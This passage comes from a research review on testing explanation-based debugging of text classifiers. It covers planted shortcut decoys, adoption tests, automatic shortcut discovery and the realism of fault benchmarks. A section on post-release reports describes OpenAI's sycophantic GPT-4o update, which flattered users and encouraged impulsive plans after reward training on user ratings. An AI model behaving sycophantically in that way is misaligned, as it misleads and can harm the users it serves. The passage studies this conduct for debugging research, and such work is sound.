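Idahl and colleagues say a decoy should be both adoptable and natural. A decoy is adoptable if the model is likely to learn it. To be adoptable, it should be simpler than the real task or predict the label much better than legitimate cues do, and it should occur often enough to affect training. The model must also be able to represent it. For example, a classifier that ignores word order cannot learn a decoy that depends on a word's position.

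A decoy is natural if it could occur in real data and people cannot easily spot it by reading the texts. If they could spot it that way, they would not need an explanation.

The most reliable way to make a model learn a decoy is to put a conspicuous word into every text, but this also makes the texts unnatural. The first SST decoy produces sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", and anyone who reads a few of them will notice the stray word. Using common words does not solve the problem. One of Rieger's examples with altered pronouns reads "pacino is the best she's been in years".

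The "movie" decoy doesn't change the text of any sentence, but the model can often predict the label from other words. For example, it can label a sentence containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" correctly from the adjectives, without using "movie". The word is also rare, occurring in less than 3.3% of the filtered data. (Idahl and colleagues call this figure the applicability, but by their own definition it is the coverage.) BERT still seems to have learned the decoy, because its accuracy on test sentences with "movie" fell to 47.5%.

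The 47.5% is for BERT on sentences with one particular word, while the 56.6% is for a recurrent network on the whole test set, so these figures don't show that "movie" misled its model more than "text" and "video" misled theirs.

### The adoption test

Planting a decoy in the data does not guarantee that it ends up in the model. To check for adoption, experimenters can proceed as follows:

1. Make two training sets that differ only in the decoy, and train the same kind of model on each, preferably several times from different random starting points.
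2. Test the decoy model on held-out data with the same decoy. It should do well, or the bug is not hidden.
3. Test both models on clean data, where the decoy is absent or unrelated to the label.
4. Test both models on affected cases, meaning texts in which the decoy points to the wrong label. The decoy model should fail and the other should not.

Idahl and colleagues describe the comparison on clean data as the way to verify adoption. They expect a substantial fall in accuracy, though they say its size depends on the decoy. The fall would be small for their own "movie" decoy. Suppose "movie" occurs in 6.5% of all test sentences, about twice its share of the filtered data, because the unfiltered test set still has its negative sentences with the word. Suppose also that accuracy on the sentences with "movie" would otherwise have been 93.1%, the figure Bastings and colleagues report for BERT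 on SST as a whole. A drop to 47.5% on these sentences would then lower overall accuracy by only 3 points.

A model's accuracy on clean data can stay about the same even when it has fully learned the planted shortcut. Bastings and colleagues kept their original training data and added 20% more examples, in which invented words determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. Averaged over the shortcuts for each dataset, accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points. But on test sets where every text contained a shortcut, BERT scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. Rieger's network, by contrast, had "text" or "video" in every training sentence, so it could predict the labels without learning sentiment. Mixed data is more useful for debugging experiments because a model that has also learned the real task still works after someone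 removes the shortcut.

The affected cases therefore deserve the most weight, but overall accuracy on them is not enough. A model that calls every sentence with "movie" positive and a model that guesses may both score 47.5% overall. They differ on the negative sentences, where accuracy would be close to zero for a model that fully adopted the "movie" decoy and about 50% for one that guesses. Accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst is called worst-group accuracy. Idahl and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for positive and negative sentences.

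A more direct check is to add the decoy to an input and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a "spurious score" for image models:

score = P(prediction is class j after adding the signal | prediction was not j before).

Class j is the class that goes with the planted signal. They counted a model as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal only if the score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal in the study. The second condition matters as much as the first because the attribution methods they examined sometimes pointed to the signal even in a normal model.

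### How the test can mislead

A model may learn to use a decoy without relying on it alone. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which all birds appeared against a sky and all dogs in front of bamboo. It classified 97% of bare backgrounds correctly, so they assumed that a correct attribution would cover only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate when given only the animal. The high score on backgrounds had shown that the network could use the decoy, but it could use the animals as well. A participant in such a study who answered that the model uses the dog would be marked wrong, although she would be partly right.

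Zhou, Booth and colleagues prevent this by weakening the honest cues. Before adding the planted feature, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A two-class model that ignores the planted feature can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.8, a model that scores 90% on a large test set must be using the planted feature at least sometimes. With r = 0.5, the feature is the only useful information, but even then a model was not guaranteed to learn it: only 70% of their 100 image models got above 95% accuracy. Random labels also leave no real task to learn, so this setting is good for testing explanations but useless for testing repairs.

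Planting a decoy also has side effects, and the adoption test may detect these rather than the model's use of the decoy. Filtering removes training examples and shifts the balance between classes, so a fairer comparison for the "movie" decoy would be a model trained after deleting the same number of negative sentences at random. Insertion can make altered texts so odd that the model treats them as a separate kind of input. Bastings and colleagues guarded against this in their two-word shortcuts by also putting one of the two words into some ordinary examples without changing the label.

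Finally, the model may learn a shortcut that nobody planned. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that the absence of a feature can serve as a cue. In Rieger's data, a network could learn to detect "text" and classify every sentence without it as negative. The word "video" would then have no effect on the predictions, and an explanation that did not highlight it would be correct. One could check this by deleting "video" from negative sentences and seeing whether any predictions change.

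The original dataset may also contain shortcuts of its own. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A participant who reported this would have found a real bug that was missing from the answer key. *UNMASK* (2026) deals with discovering and verifying shortcuts in text classifiers.

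### Later text datasets

None of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey had used inserted decoys. Researchers have since built several text datasets with planted shortcuts, mostly to test how robust models are. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic of those covered here, with seven types of shortcut. Some are inserted words, such as "honestly", one of 15 synonyms for it, or the name of a country or city. Others are differences in style, created by having a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual tone, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The last two types concern the subject. For example, a review of how a beer feels in the mouth also discusses its smell.

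One of these decoys is the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. It appears in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. A factor λ between 0 and 1 multiplies all these percentages. If the five ratings are equally common, λ = 1 gives a coverage of 50% and a productivity of 0.4, twice the baseline of 0.2. At λ = 0.6 the coverage falls to 30%, but the productivity is still 0.4. For this decoy, then, the "strength" of the shortcut, as Zhou, Tang and colleagues call it, is how often the word occurs.

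To check whether a model has learned the decoy, they use a second test set in which the percentages are reversed. On a task with four emotions, BERT's accuracy with the "honestly" decoy fell from 91.4% on the ordinary test set to 20.3% on the reversed one. Guessing would give 25%, so the decoy was steering the model toward wrong answers. The table shows how far macro F1 fell on the same task.

| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
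|---|---|---|---|
| "honestly" | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.229 |
| Synonyms | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| Country or city | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Formal or casual | 0.491 | 0.359 | 0.315 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.367 |

BERT learned the country-or-city decoy thoroughly, while the two Llama models hardly used it. Experimenters therefore have to repeat the adoption test when they move a decoy to a new model. The style decoys misled all three models, and a person could hardly correct this by crossing out words.

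Spreading a shortcut over several words also makes it less prominent in an explanation. In BERT's predictions on Yelp, the word "honestly" had an average Shapley value of 1.579 in favour of five stars. When 15 synonyms shared the role, the average fell by almost four fifths, to 0.332, but the damage to macro F1 on the reversed test set fell by only about a third, from 0.310 to 0.203.

The rewritten texts are less reliable than the ones with inserted words. Zhou, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may change the true label of a lukewarm review, and that it can cut long texts short or pad short ones with irrelevant material. On the emotion task, BERT scored 73.7% on the ordinary test set with author styles and about 91% with inserted words, which suggests that the rewriting removed some of the emotion.

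*Truth over Tricks* (2025) adds another way to check that a model learned a planted shortcut, which is to test it on the shortcut itself. The researchers trained misinformation detectors on news to which a language model had added sentiment as a shortcut. The detectors failed to learn whether a story was authentic, but they became better at telling positive texts from negative ones when tested on 1,000 of each from each of two sentiment datasets. Explicit injections significantly harmed the detectors, but implicit ones did not.

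*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trains a language model on invented biographies in which the shortcut is the person's surname. A coefficient ρ sets the probability that the surname determines an attribute of the person. Since everyone has a surname, ρ changes the cue's productivity but not its coverage, whereas λ changes the coverage of "honestly" and leaves its productivity the same.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a filtered decoy much like "movie", but based on a concept instead of a word. In its training data for Llama 3 8B, reviews that mention ambiance always have a sentiment of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training on the decoy lowered the model's accuracy on test data with this pattern reversed. But the researchers had made the pattern easier to learn by adding tags to the prompts that named the concepts. This also made the decoy less natural, since a person reading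 the prompts could see the tags. In a second dataset, with food as the concept, they left the tags out.

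## How do planted bugs differ from the bugs of trained and deployed models?

Planting a bug gives experimenters a known answer, but most early studies of explanation-based debugging did not plant one. Ten of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed used shortcuts already in the training data. Of the other five, three injected wrong labels and two relied only on a small training set.

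Critics still objected that the bugs in these studies were often too easy or unrealistic. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this criticism to *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a conference tutorial by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh (2020). Two of the three had worked on such experiments themselves, Singh on the newsgroups experiment with Ribeiro and Adebayo on the tests with classifiers of birds and dogs.

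Planted bugs are criticized as much for being obvious as for being artificial, but a bug can be one without being the other. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages was an obvious bug that nobody planted. Zhou, Tang and colleagues planted a formal writing style in their reviews, an artificial bug that can't be identified from any single word.

Five of the 15 studies used the 20 Newsgroups dataset, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this choice to the dataset's many accidental patterns. For example, some punctuation marks are more common in one class because of a few writers' habits. So a method that gets people to strike out names and punctuation would look good in up to a third of these studies. The survey also cites a finding by Smith-Renner and colleagues that feedback improves a model only slightly when it is already reasonably good. Experiments that start from a bad model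 may therefore overstate how much a developer would gain from feedback.

In the studies' defence, simple preprocessing does not always remove such bugs. Without the message headers, the newsgroups classifier learned another shortcut instead, and in the test on abusive language, reducing the gender bias made the classifier worse overall.

### Finding natural shortcuts and checking that the model uses them

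Natural bugs come without a list of correct answers. *UNMASK* is an attempt to provide one for shortcuts that a dataset already contains. Its main test used MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, with BERT and RoBERTa as the classifiers. The process is fully automatic, so it is not human debugging, but it could supply bugs for experiments with people.

In the pipeline's first step, a language model reads a sample of 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur although the task does not logically require them. It must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any input, because a description such as "contains a strong negation" leaves room for interpretation. Another language model compares the code's output with the description and sends faulty code back for rewriting. The pipeline then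 merges patterns that are nearly the same.

Next comes a statistical filter, which uses the odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the label when the pattern is present) / (odds of the label when it is absent).

In MNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction". If the dataset's three labels are equally common and the word is rare, about 59% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. To pass the filter, a pattern needs a large enough odds ratio and a significant association with a label, after a correction for the number of patterns tried. It must then pass again on held-out data. The filter can also discard patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a label, since these may belong to the label's definition.

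The pipeline's results so far describe only the dataset. The next step tests the classifier on examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label differs from the label associated with it. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should predict the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern. This resembles the test of a planted decoy on affected cases.

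A higher rate on such examples could still have another cause, so the last check changes the text. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B, a language model from a different developer, judges whether the label still holds, and if it does not, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted pair of texts, the pipeline calculates

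Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where y is the label that goes with the pattern and p is the classifier's probability for it. The pattern counts as a shortcut of this classifier if the average Δp is significantly below zero and amounts to a fall of more than 3 percentage points.

On MNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical filter. They included three versions of word overlap between the two sentences, which correlates with entailment, and negation in the second sentence, which correlates with contradiction. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, in each of three training runs. The three that only BERT used were contradiction patterns. Neither model used the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01, far higher than that of "never" alone.

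The pipeline confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment analysis. The filter passed ten lexical patterns each for SST-2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and for IMDB film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five SST-2 patterns and eight IMDB patterns occurred often enough to be tested with the edits, and none passed that test. *UNMASK* explains that reviewers express sentiment through sentiment words, so these words belong to the task. The edit also has to leave a negative review negative, so it might replace "boring" with "dull", and a classifier that has learned both words would hardly change its prediction. This part of the study used a single training run of BERT.

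So a correlation in the data need not be a bug in the model. The classifier may ignore it, as both models ignored the "always" and "never" pattern, or it may be a legitimate clue. For the toxic comments in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the ten words with the strongest statistical link to a label were all insults, which a classifier should take into account. An experimenter who treats every strong correlation as a bug would mark participants wrong for leaving such words alone. RoBERTa also lacked three of BERT's shortcuts, so an experimenter who carries a natural bug over to a new model has to check again that the model relies on it, just as with a decoy.

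In a sample of 100 edits that passed the check, 94 had kept the correct label. When a text contains several patterns, the pipeline normally removes them together, so Δp is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The three versions of word overlap probably often occur together, so BERT may have fewer than nine separate faults. The three versions may well be one bug in the survey's sense.

A bigger gap is that the pipeline misses differences in topic or style and anything else that a line of code cannot test for. The zero for IMDB means that BERT did not depend on the eight patterns tested, but it could still have other bugs. The evidence that Bastings and colleagues cite about ratings such as "3 out of 10" concerns BERT models trained on the same reviews. BERT and RoBERTa were also convenient test cases, because earlier research had established which shortcuts each uses.

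*UNMASK* compares several existing techniques for repairing the models. In one, called product of experts, a small classifier learns from the confirmed patterns alone, and the main model trains alongside it. The main model then gains little by learning what the small one already predicts. A weighted version of this technique raised BERT's accuracy from about 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading and guessing gives 50%. The standard deviation between training runs was more than 4 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only about 4 points.

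Deep Feature Reweighting, the technique that worked best on CivilComments, retrains only the last layer, using a sample in which each label is equally common with and without each pattern. It raised worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 combinations of label and social group, from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that relied on hand-made group labels reached 70.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The automatic patterns covered six of the eight social groups and missed "male" and "female".

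These gains do not prove that the pipeline's patterns were the right ones. Deep Feature Reweighting still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8% when the ten insults replaced those patterns, though results varied widely between runs. With a product of experts, the insults did better than the pipeline's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%. A repair can improve a score without removing the fault that the experimenters had in mind, so they should test for that fault separately.

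### How real are the "real" faults in benchmarks?

Software engineers have collected and rebuilt faults that developers reported, so that others can test debugging tools on them. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) checked how faithful these reconstructions are. They examined 490 faults from five benchmarks and excluded 185, for instance because the source link was dead, the "fault" was a how-to question, or the faulty and repaired programs were identical. Of the remaining 305, 84% came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the rest from GitHub.

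They then applied four conditions of realism:

| Condition | Faults that meet it (of 305) |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 161 (52.8%) |
| The repair matches one in the source | 222 (72.8%) |
| The training data matches the source | 219 (71.8%) |
| The training data is realistic | 130 (42.6%) |
| All four | 47 (15.4%) |

Some of the mismatches are drastic. One Stack Overflow user's model predicted zero whenever the true value was negative, and the post listed some true values as an illustration. The benchmark's builders did not have the user's dataset, so they split this list into eight columns and used it as the training data. Another user's model had only 10% accuracy on handwritten digits because of a typing error, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's repair also changes two activation functions and the batch size. A third post already contained toy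 data, which the benchmark kept: rows of 128 ones labelled "true" and rows of 128 zeros labelled "false".

Jahangirova and colleagues trace much of this to Stack Overflow posts, which often omit part of the code or data and describe the problem vaguely, for example as "low accuracy". Someone has to fill these gaps to get a program that runs, which in their view is not very different from planting faults by hand. Researchers also built four of the five benchmarks to evaluate their own tools, and may have unconsciously favoured faults those tools could handle.

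The 15.4% should not be taken as a general rate, because nearly half of the faults, 142 of 305, come from one benchmark of tensor shape errors, which arise when the dimensions of two arrays don't fit together. Only one of these faults meets all four conditions, but realistic training data hardly matters for such errors. If the two data conditions are waived for this benchmark, 90 of the 305 faults qualify, or 30%. If the benchmark is left out, 46 of 163 qualify, or 28%, so most of the "real" faults fail the test either way.

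Jahangirova and colleagues waived the data conditions in this way when they tried to reproduce the faults. They ran the faulty and repaired versions of each program 20 times. They counted a fault that lowered performance as reproduced only if the worst run of the repaired version was at least as good as the best run of the faulty one. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), including 29 tensor shape errors but only 20 of the 46 other faults. Some programs depended on outdated software. In one benchmark, the repair made no significant difference to nine faults and made two worse.

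DeepCrime, a program that plants faults in deep learning code, can recreate only 62 of the 305 reported faults, partly because it has no operation for tensor shapes. Jahangirova and colleagues cite an evaluation in which repair tools did better on real faults than on planted ones. The planted faults were in more complex models with larger training sets, while many of the faults from Stack Overflow were in small exercises.

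A real fault may also have more than one good repair. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested four tools for locating the parts of a model that need changing. When they counted only the known repair as correct, the best average recall (the share of necessary changes that a tool identified) was 0.31. They then searched for other changes that improved the model at least as much, training each candidate ten times to average out chance. When they accepted these too, the best recall rose to 0.61. Experiments on human debugging could also miss valid repairs, for example by counting only a struck-out word as correct when a participant proposes new training examples that would fix the shortcut just as well.

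The percentages from this research are weak evidence about language models. The most common fault in the five benchmarks is a wrong activation function. Of the 90 faults with a well-known dataset, 52 involved images of handwritten digits and three involved film reviews. The faults are mostly mistakes in programming or design, which an explanation of a prediction would rarely reveal.

The four conditions, however, are useful for language models too. The newsgroups experiment does well on the data conditions, since the messages are genuine and nobody altered them to create the bug. But no developer reported this bug in a product or published a repair for it, so there is no source for checking the other two conditions. Outsiders usually don't have a commercial language model's training data, or the faulty version once the company has withdrawn it, so they have to rely on what the company chooses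 to tell them.

### What developers report after release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company noticed this from early usage and user feedback over the weekend. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

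OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

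OpenAI tentatively attributes the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model to produce responses that score highly on such signals. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also relied on what users liked, so it shared a bias with the training, much as a classifier's test data might contain the same decoy as its training data.

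A second account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a stranger fault, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in tone. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across both words asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI investigated again.

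This time, the company looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate about 78 times as high as without it. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The words also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, possibly because the company reused outputs containing them as training examples.

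To stop the habit, OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it. The investigation also found that the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. People who cross out words in a classifier face the same difficulty, since the same word can be a bad habit in one text and correct in another.

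Of the faults described here, this one is closest to what the experiments test, because it showed up in single words that anyone could recognise. But those words were in the model's output, and the fault lay in a reward signal. No evaluation score had dropped sharply. A feature attribution for one response might have shown which words of the prompt led to "goblin", but the investigators found the cause by comparing many responses and their rewards.

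In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the product and says the problems were all fixed by 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), symptoms differed widely between users because each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Taken together, the complaints would have looked like many faults with no common pattern.

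The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) stresses that the models were not to blame. One fault was in the software around the model, which was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting the reasoning at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. LeadDev reports that Anthropic also added an instruction on 16 April that limited responses between tool calls to 25 words. This measurably reduced code quality, and Anthropic reverted it four days later.

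The software's deletion of the model's earlier reasoning can count as a bug under the definition that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use, because it contaminates the process that leads to an output. But a feature attribution scores only the text the model received, so it cannot score the deleted reasoning. A developer who looked only at such explanations might conclude that the model had learned to ignore earlier steps, and might retrain it unnecessarily.

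### Why these reports are a biased sample

These cases show that such faults occur, but not how common they are. All of them became public after users complained. When OpenAI first wrote about the sycophantic update, Willison (2025) found it notable that the company had published anything on the subject, and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* also presents OpenAI's account as a response to public talk about the creatures. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's explanation came after weeks of user backlash.

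Faults that users cannot easily see are therefore likely to be missing. A goblin is easy to spot and funny enough to share. If a hate speech classifier wrongly removes a comment because it contains the word "muslims", the person who wrote it has no way to know about the other deleted comments. An assistant that gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might go unnoticed for even longer, because each patient sees only her own answers.

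Companies also decide what to publish and when. An executive at a consultancy told LeadDev that Anthropic's account appeared about seven weeks after the first of the three faults. Outsiders can't rerun the training to check whether the published cause is correct. In their accounts, the companies leave out bugs that developers caught before release, which may be the ones debugging methods handle best, and don't say how many other faults they investigated in the same period.

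A random sample of failures would be better evidence. A company could draw several hundred failed responses from its logs, have people work out the cause of each, and publish the proportion due to each cause. The result would no longer depend on which failures drew the loudest complaints, though it would still miss failures that nobody recognises.

### Why the mix of bugs can change which method wins

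The bug distribution matters because a method that repairs one kind of bug well may be poor at another. Let fₖ be the share of all bugs that are of kind k, and rₖ the share of these that a method repairs. The method's overall repair rate is then

R = Σₖ fₖ rₖ.

In an invented example, method A repairs 90% of word shortcuts but only 10% of rare bugs, while method B repairs 60% of word shortcuts and 50% of rare bugs. A rare bug here is one that affects few texts, and a model may have many different rare bugs.

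| Mix of bugs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% word shortcuts, 10% rare bugs | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59% |
| 30% word shortcuts, 70% rare bugs | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53% |

The methods are equally good when word shortcuts make up about 57% of the bugs. On a benchmark that contains only word shortcuts, A would lead by 90% to 60%, and a developer who relied on that benchmark would choose the wrong method if their models mostly had rare bugs.

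Bugs also differ in how much harm they do. If hₖ is the average harm from a bug of kind k, the share of the total harm that a method prevents is

H = Σₖ fₖ hₖ rₖ / Σₖ fₖ hₖ.

A was far ahead on the mix with 90% word shortcuts, but if a rare bug does ten times as much harm as a word shortcut, A prevents 48% of the harm and B prevents 55%. They prevent equal amounts of harm when a rare bug is 6.75 times as harmful. Since nobody has measured the mix or the harm for language models in use, an overall repair rate from any current benchmark depends on weights that its builders chose, deliberately or not.

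Rankings do change in this way with real models. In *UNMASK*, Deep Feature Reweighting raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 12.9 points, but on natural language inference it did no better than ordinary training. The weighted product of experts gained 12.6 points on HANS but only 5.7 on CivilComments. Both repairs targeted natural shortcuts that the pipeline had found, so the change in rankings was not due to a difference between planted and real bugs.

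A benchmark that copies the true mix of bugs may have too few rare ones to compare methods on them. If it has 20 bugs and 10% are rare, it has only two rare bugs. In the example above, B is five times as good as A at repairing rare bugs, but A would still repair at least as many of the two as B about 35% of the time by chance. Benchmark builders would do better to include as many rare bugs as common ones and report the repair rate for each kind. A developer can then weight the rates to match the mix of bugs in her own models.

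## How much human time does it take to find a rare bug?

If a bug affects one text in a thousand, a person who reads explanations one at a time may see many hundreds of harmless ones before she meets it. Her time is only part of the cost. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni divide the cost by the three steps of debugging. For local explanations, the total time is roughly

T = n(t_E + t_H) + r·t_U,

where n is the number of texts, t_E the time to compute one explanation, t_H the time a person spends on it, r the number of updates and t_U the time for one update.

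None of the 15 studies in their survey measured more than part of this total. Three studies with simulated feedback reported how much the model improved for a given number of explanations, but did not measure t_H. Two others measured human time but left out the computing.

Computing an explanation can take longer than reading it. *JoPA* (2024) presents a method that picks out the words in a prompt that best account for a language model's answer. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the method took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum, the software library that XMD uses for its explanations, took 20 to 30 minutes, depending on the dataset. Using explanations to update a model also slows the updates. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, one training iteration usually took 50 seconds with the loss term for importance scores and 30 seconds without it.

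### How many texts does a person have to read?

Suppose that a bug affects a share c of all texts, and that a reader who sees the explanation of an affected text notices the bug with probability q. Each randomly drawn text then gives her a chance of cq to find it. The probability that she misses it in all of n texts is (1 − cq)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of noticing the bug at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so

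n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − cq).

When cq is small, n is about 3/(cq), so halving either c or q doubles the number of texts to read. The first two rows of the table use 3.3%, the upper limit that *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* gives for the "movie" decoy. The hours are based on 60 seconds per text.

| Affected texts (c) | Chance of noticing (q) | Texts to read (n) | Human time |
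|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1 | 90 | 1.5 hours |
| 3.3% | 0.5 | 181 | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5,990 | 100 hours |

Computing 2,995 explanations would take about 12 hours at 15 seconds each, but about 40 days at Captum's fastest average.

The formula assumes that each text gives an independent chance of noticing the bug, which is doubtful for a human reader. If half of all readers would notice the bug every time and the other half never would, q is 0.5 on average, but a reader in the second half won't find it in any number of texts. Adding a second reader would then help more than having the first read for another three hours. One sighting may also not be enough. A single positive review with "movie" highlighted looks harmless, and a reader might become suspicious only at the third such review. For a 95% chance of three sightings at c = 3.3%, she would need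 189 texts instead of 90.

However, n is the number of texts needed to find one particular bug. If a model has 20 bugs that each affect a different 0.1% of texts, an attentive reader has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within 149 texts. Reading those texts would take her two and a half hours, and she might still not have found the other 19 bugs.

Many experiments show participants only texts that the bug affects, which effectively sets c = 1. With q = 0.5, five texts then give a 97% chance of success. The participant finishes in five minutes, whereas finding the "movie" decoy in a random sample would take three hours.

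This design can also hide differences between explanation methods. Suppose people notice a bug in 90% of affected texts with one method and 45% with another. After ten affected texts, more than 99% of people in both groups would have noticed it. After 90 random texts at c = 3.3%, 93% and 74% would have.

### Choosing which explanations people see

A developer with limited time can try to raise c by selecting texts that are more likely to show a bug. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used, favours texts containing words that have large weights across many explanations. A word that occurs in one text in a thousand has little total weight, so SP-LIME tends to select that text late or not at all. SP-LIME also needs explanations for the whole pool before it can choose ten texts. At 15 seconds each, explaining a pool of 10,000 would take about 42 hours.

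Active learning methods try to choose the texts from which a model would learn most if a person labelled them. Teso and Kersting, whose study is one of the 15 in the survey, used active learning to choose texts to explain. Many of these methods pick the texts the model is least certain about, so they pass over texts where a shortcut can make the model very confident. Choosing also takes time. *XAL* (2023) measured one round of selection with 7,090 training texts on a single graphics processor. Four simple methods took 2 minutes each, *XAL*'s own method took 21, and a method that looks for representative texts took 54. If the program selects again after every few answers, the person will spend much of the session waiting.

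Two of the surveyed studies explained only the model's errors on validation data, which can save a lot of reading. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of texts wrong, and a bug affects 1% of texts and causes an error in half of them. The bug then accounts for 5% of the errors, so an attentive reader needs 59 errors instead of 299 random texts. But reading only errors misses a shortcut that also holds in the validation data, because the shortcut produces correct predictions there. In the filtered reviews with the "movie" decoy, every sentence containing "movie" is positive, so relying on the word causes no errors for the reader to see.

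In its view of single sentences, *XMD* shows only texts that the model classified correctly. The scores refer to the predicted label, so feedback on a wrong prediction could reinforce the mistake. The user may see the model use a shortcut here, but not the errors the shortcut causes.

Clustering groups texts with similar explanations so that a person can inspect a whole group at once. If a model labels hundreds of reviews based on the word "movie", a person should be able to notice this from a few examples in that cluster. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes this approach as promising but does not test it with people. A bug that affects only a handful of texts may go unnoticed in a larger cluster, and the computer still has to generate an explanation for every text before clustering them.

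One can also explain a group of predictions together, such as all the texts that a classifier wrongly labels as hateful. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni thought this worth studying but knew of no debugging experiment that used it. The method depends on choosing the right group, and several tools try to find one automatically. *iSEA* (2022) searches for the kinds of text with the highest error rates and lets people modify them or define their own. *SEAL* (2022) clusters the errors and uses a language model to name what the texts in each cluster have in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023) looks for combinations of words that occur mainly in misclassified texts. If "how" and "many" often appear together in errors, for example, the model may have trouble with counting. All three tools start from errors, so they too miss a shortcut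 that gives the right answers.

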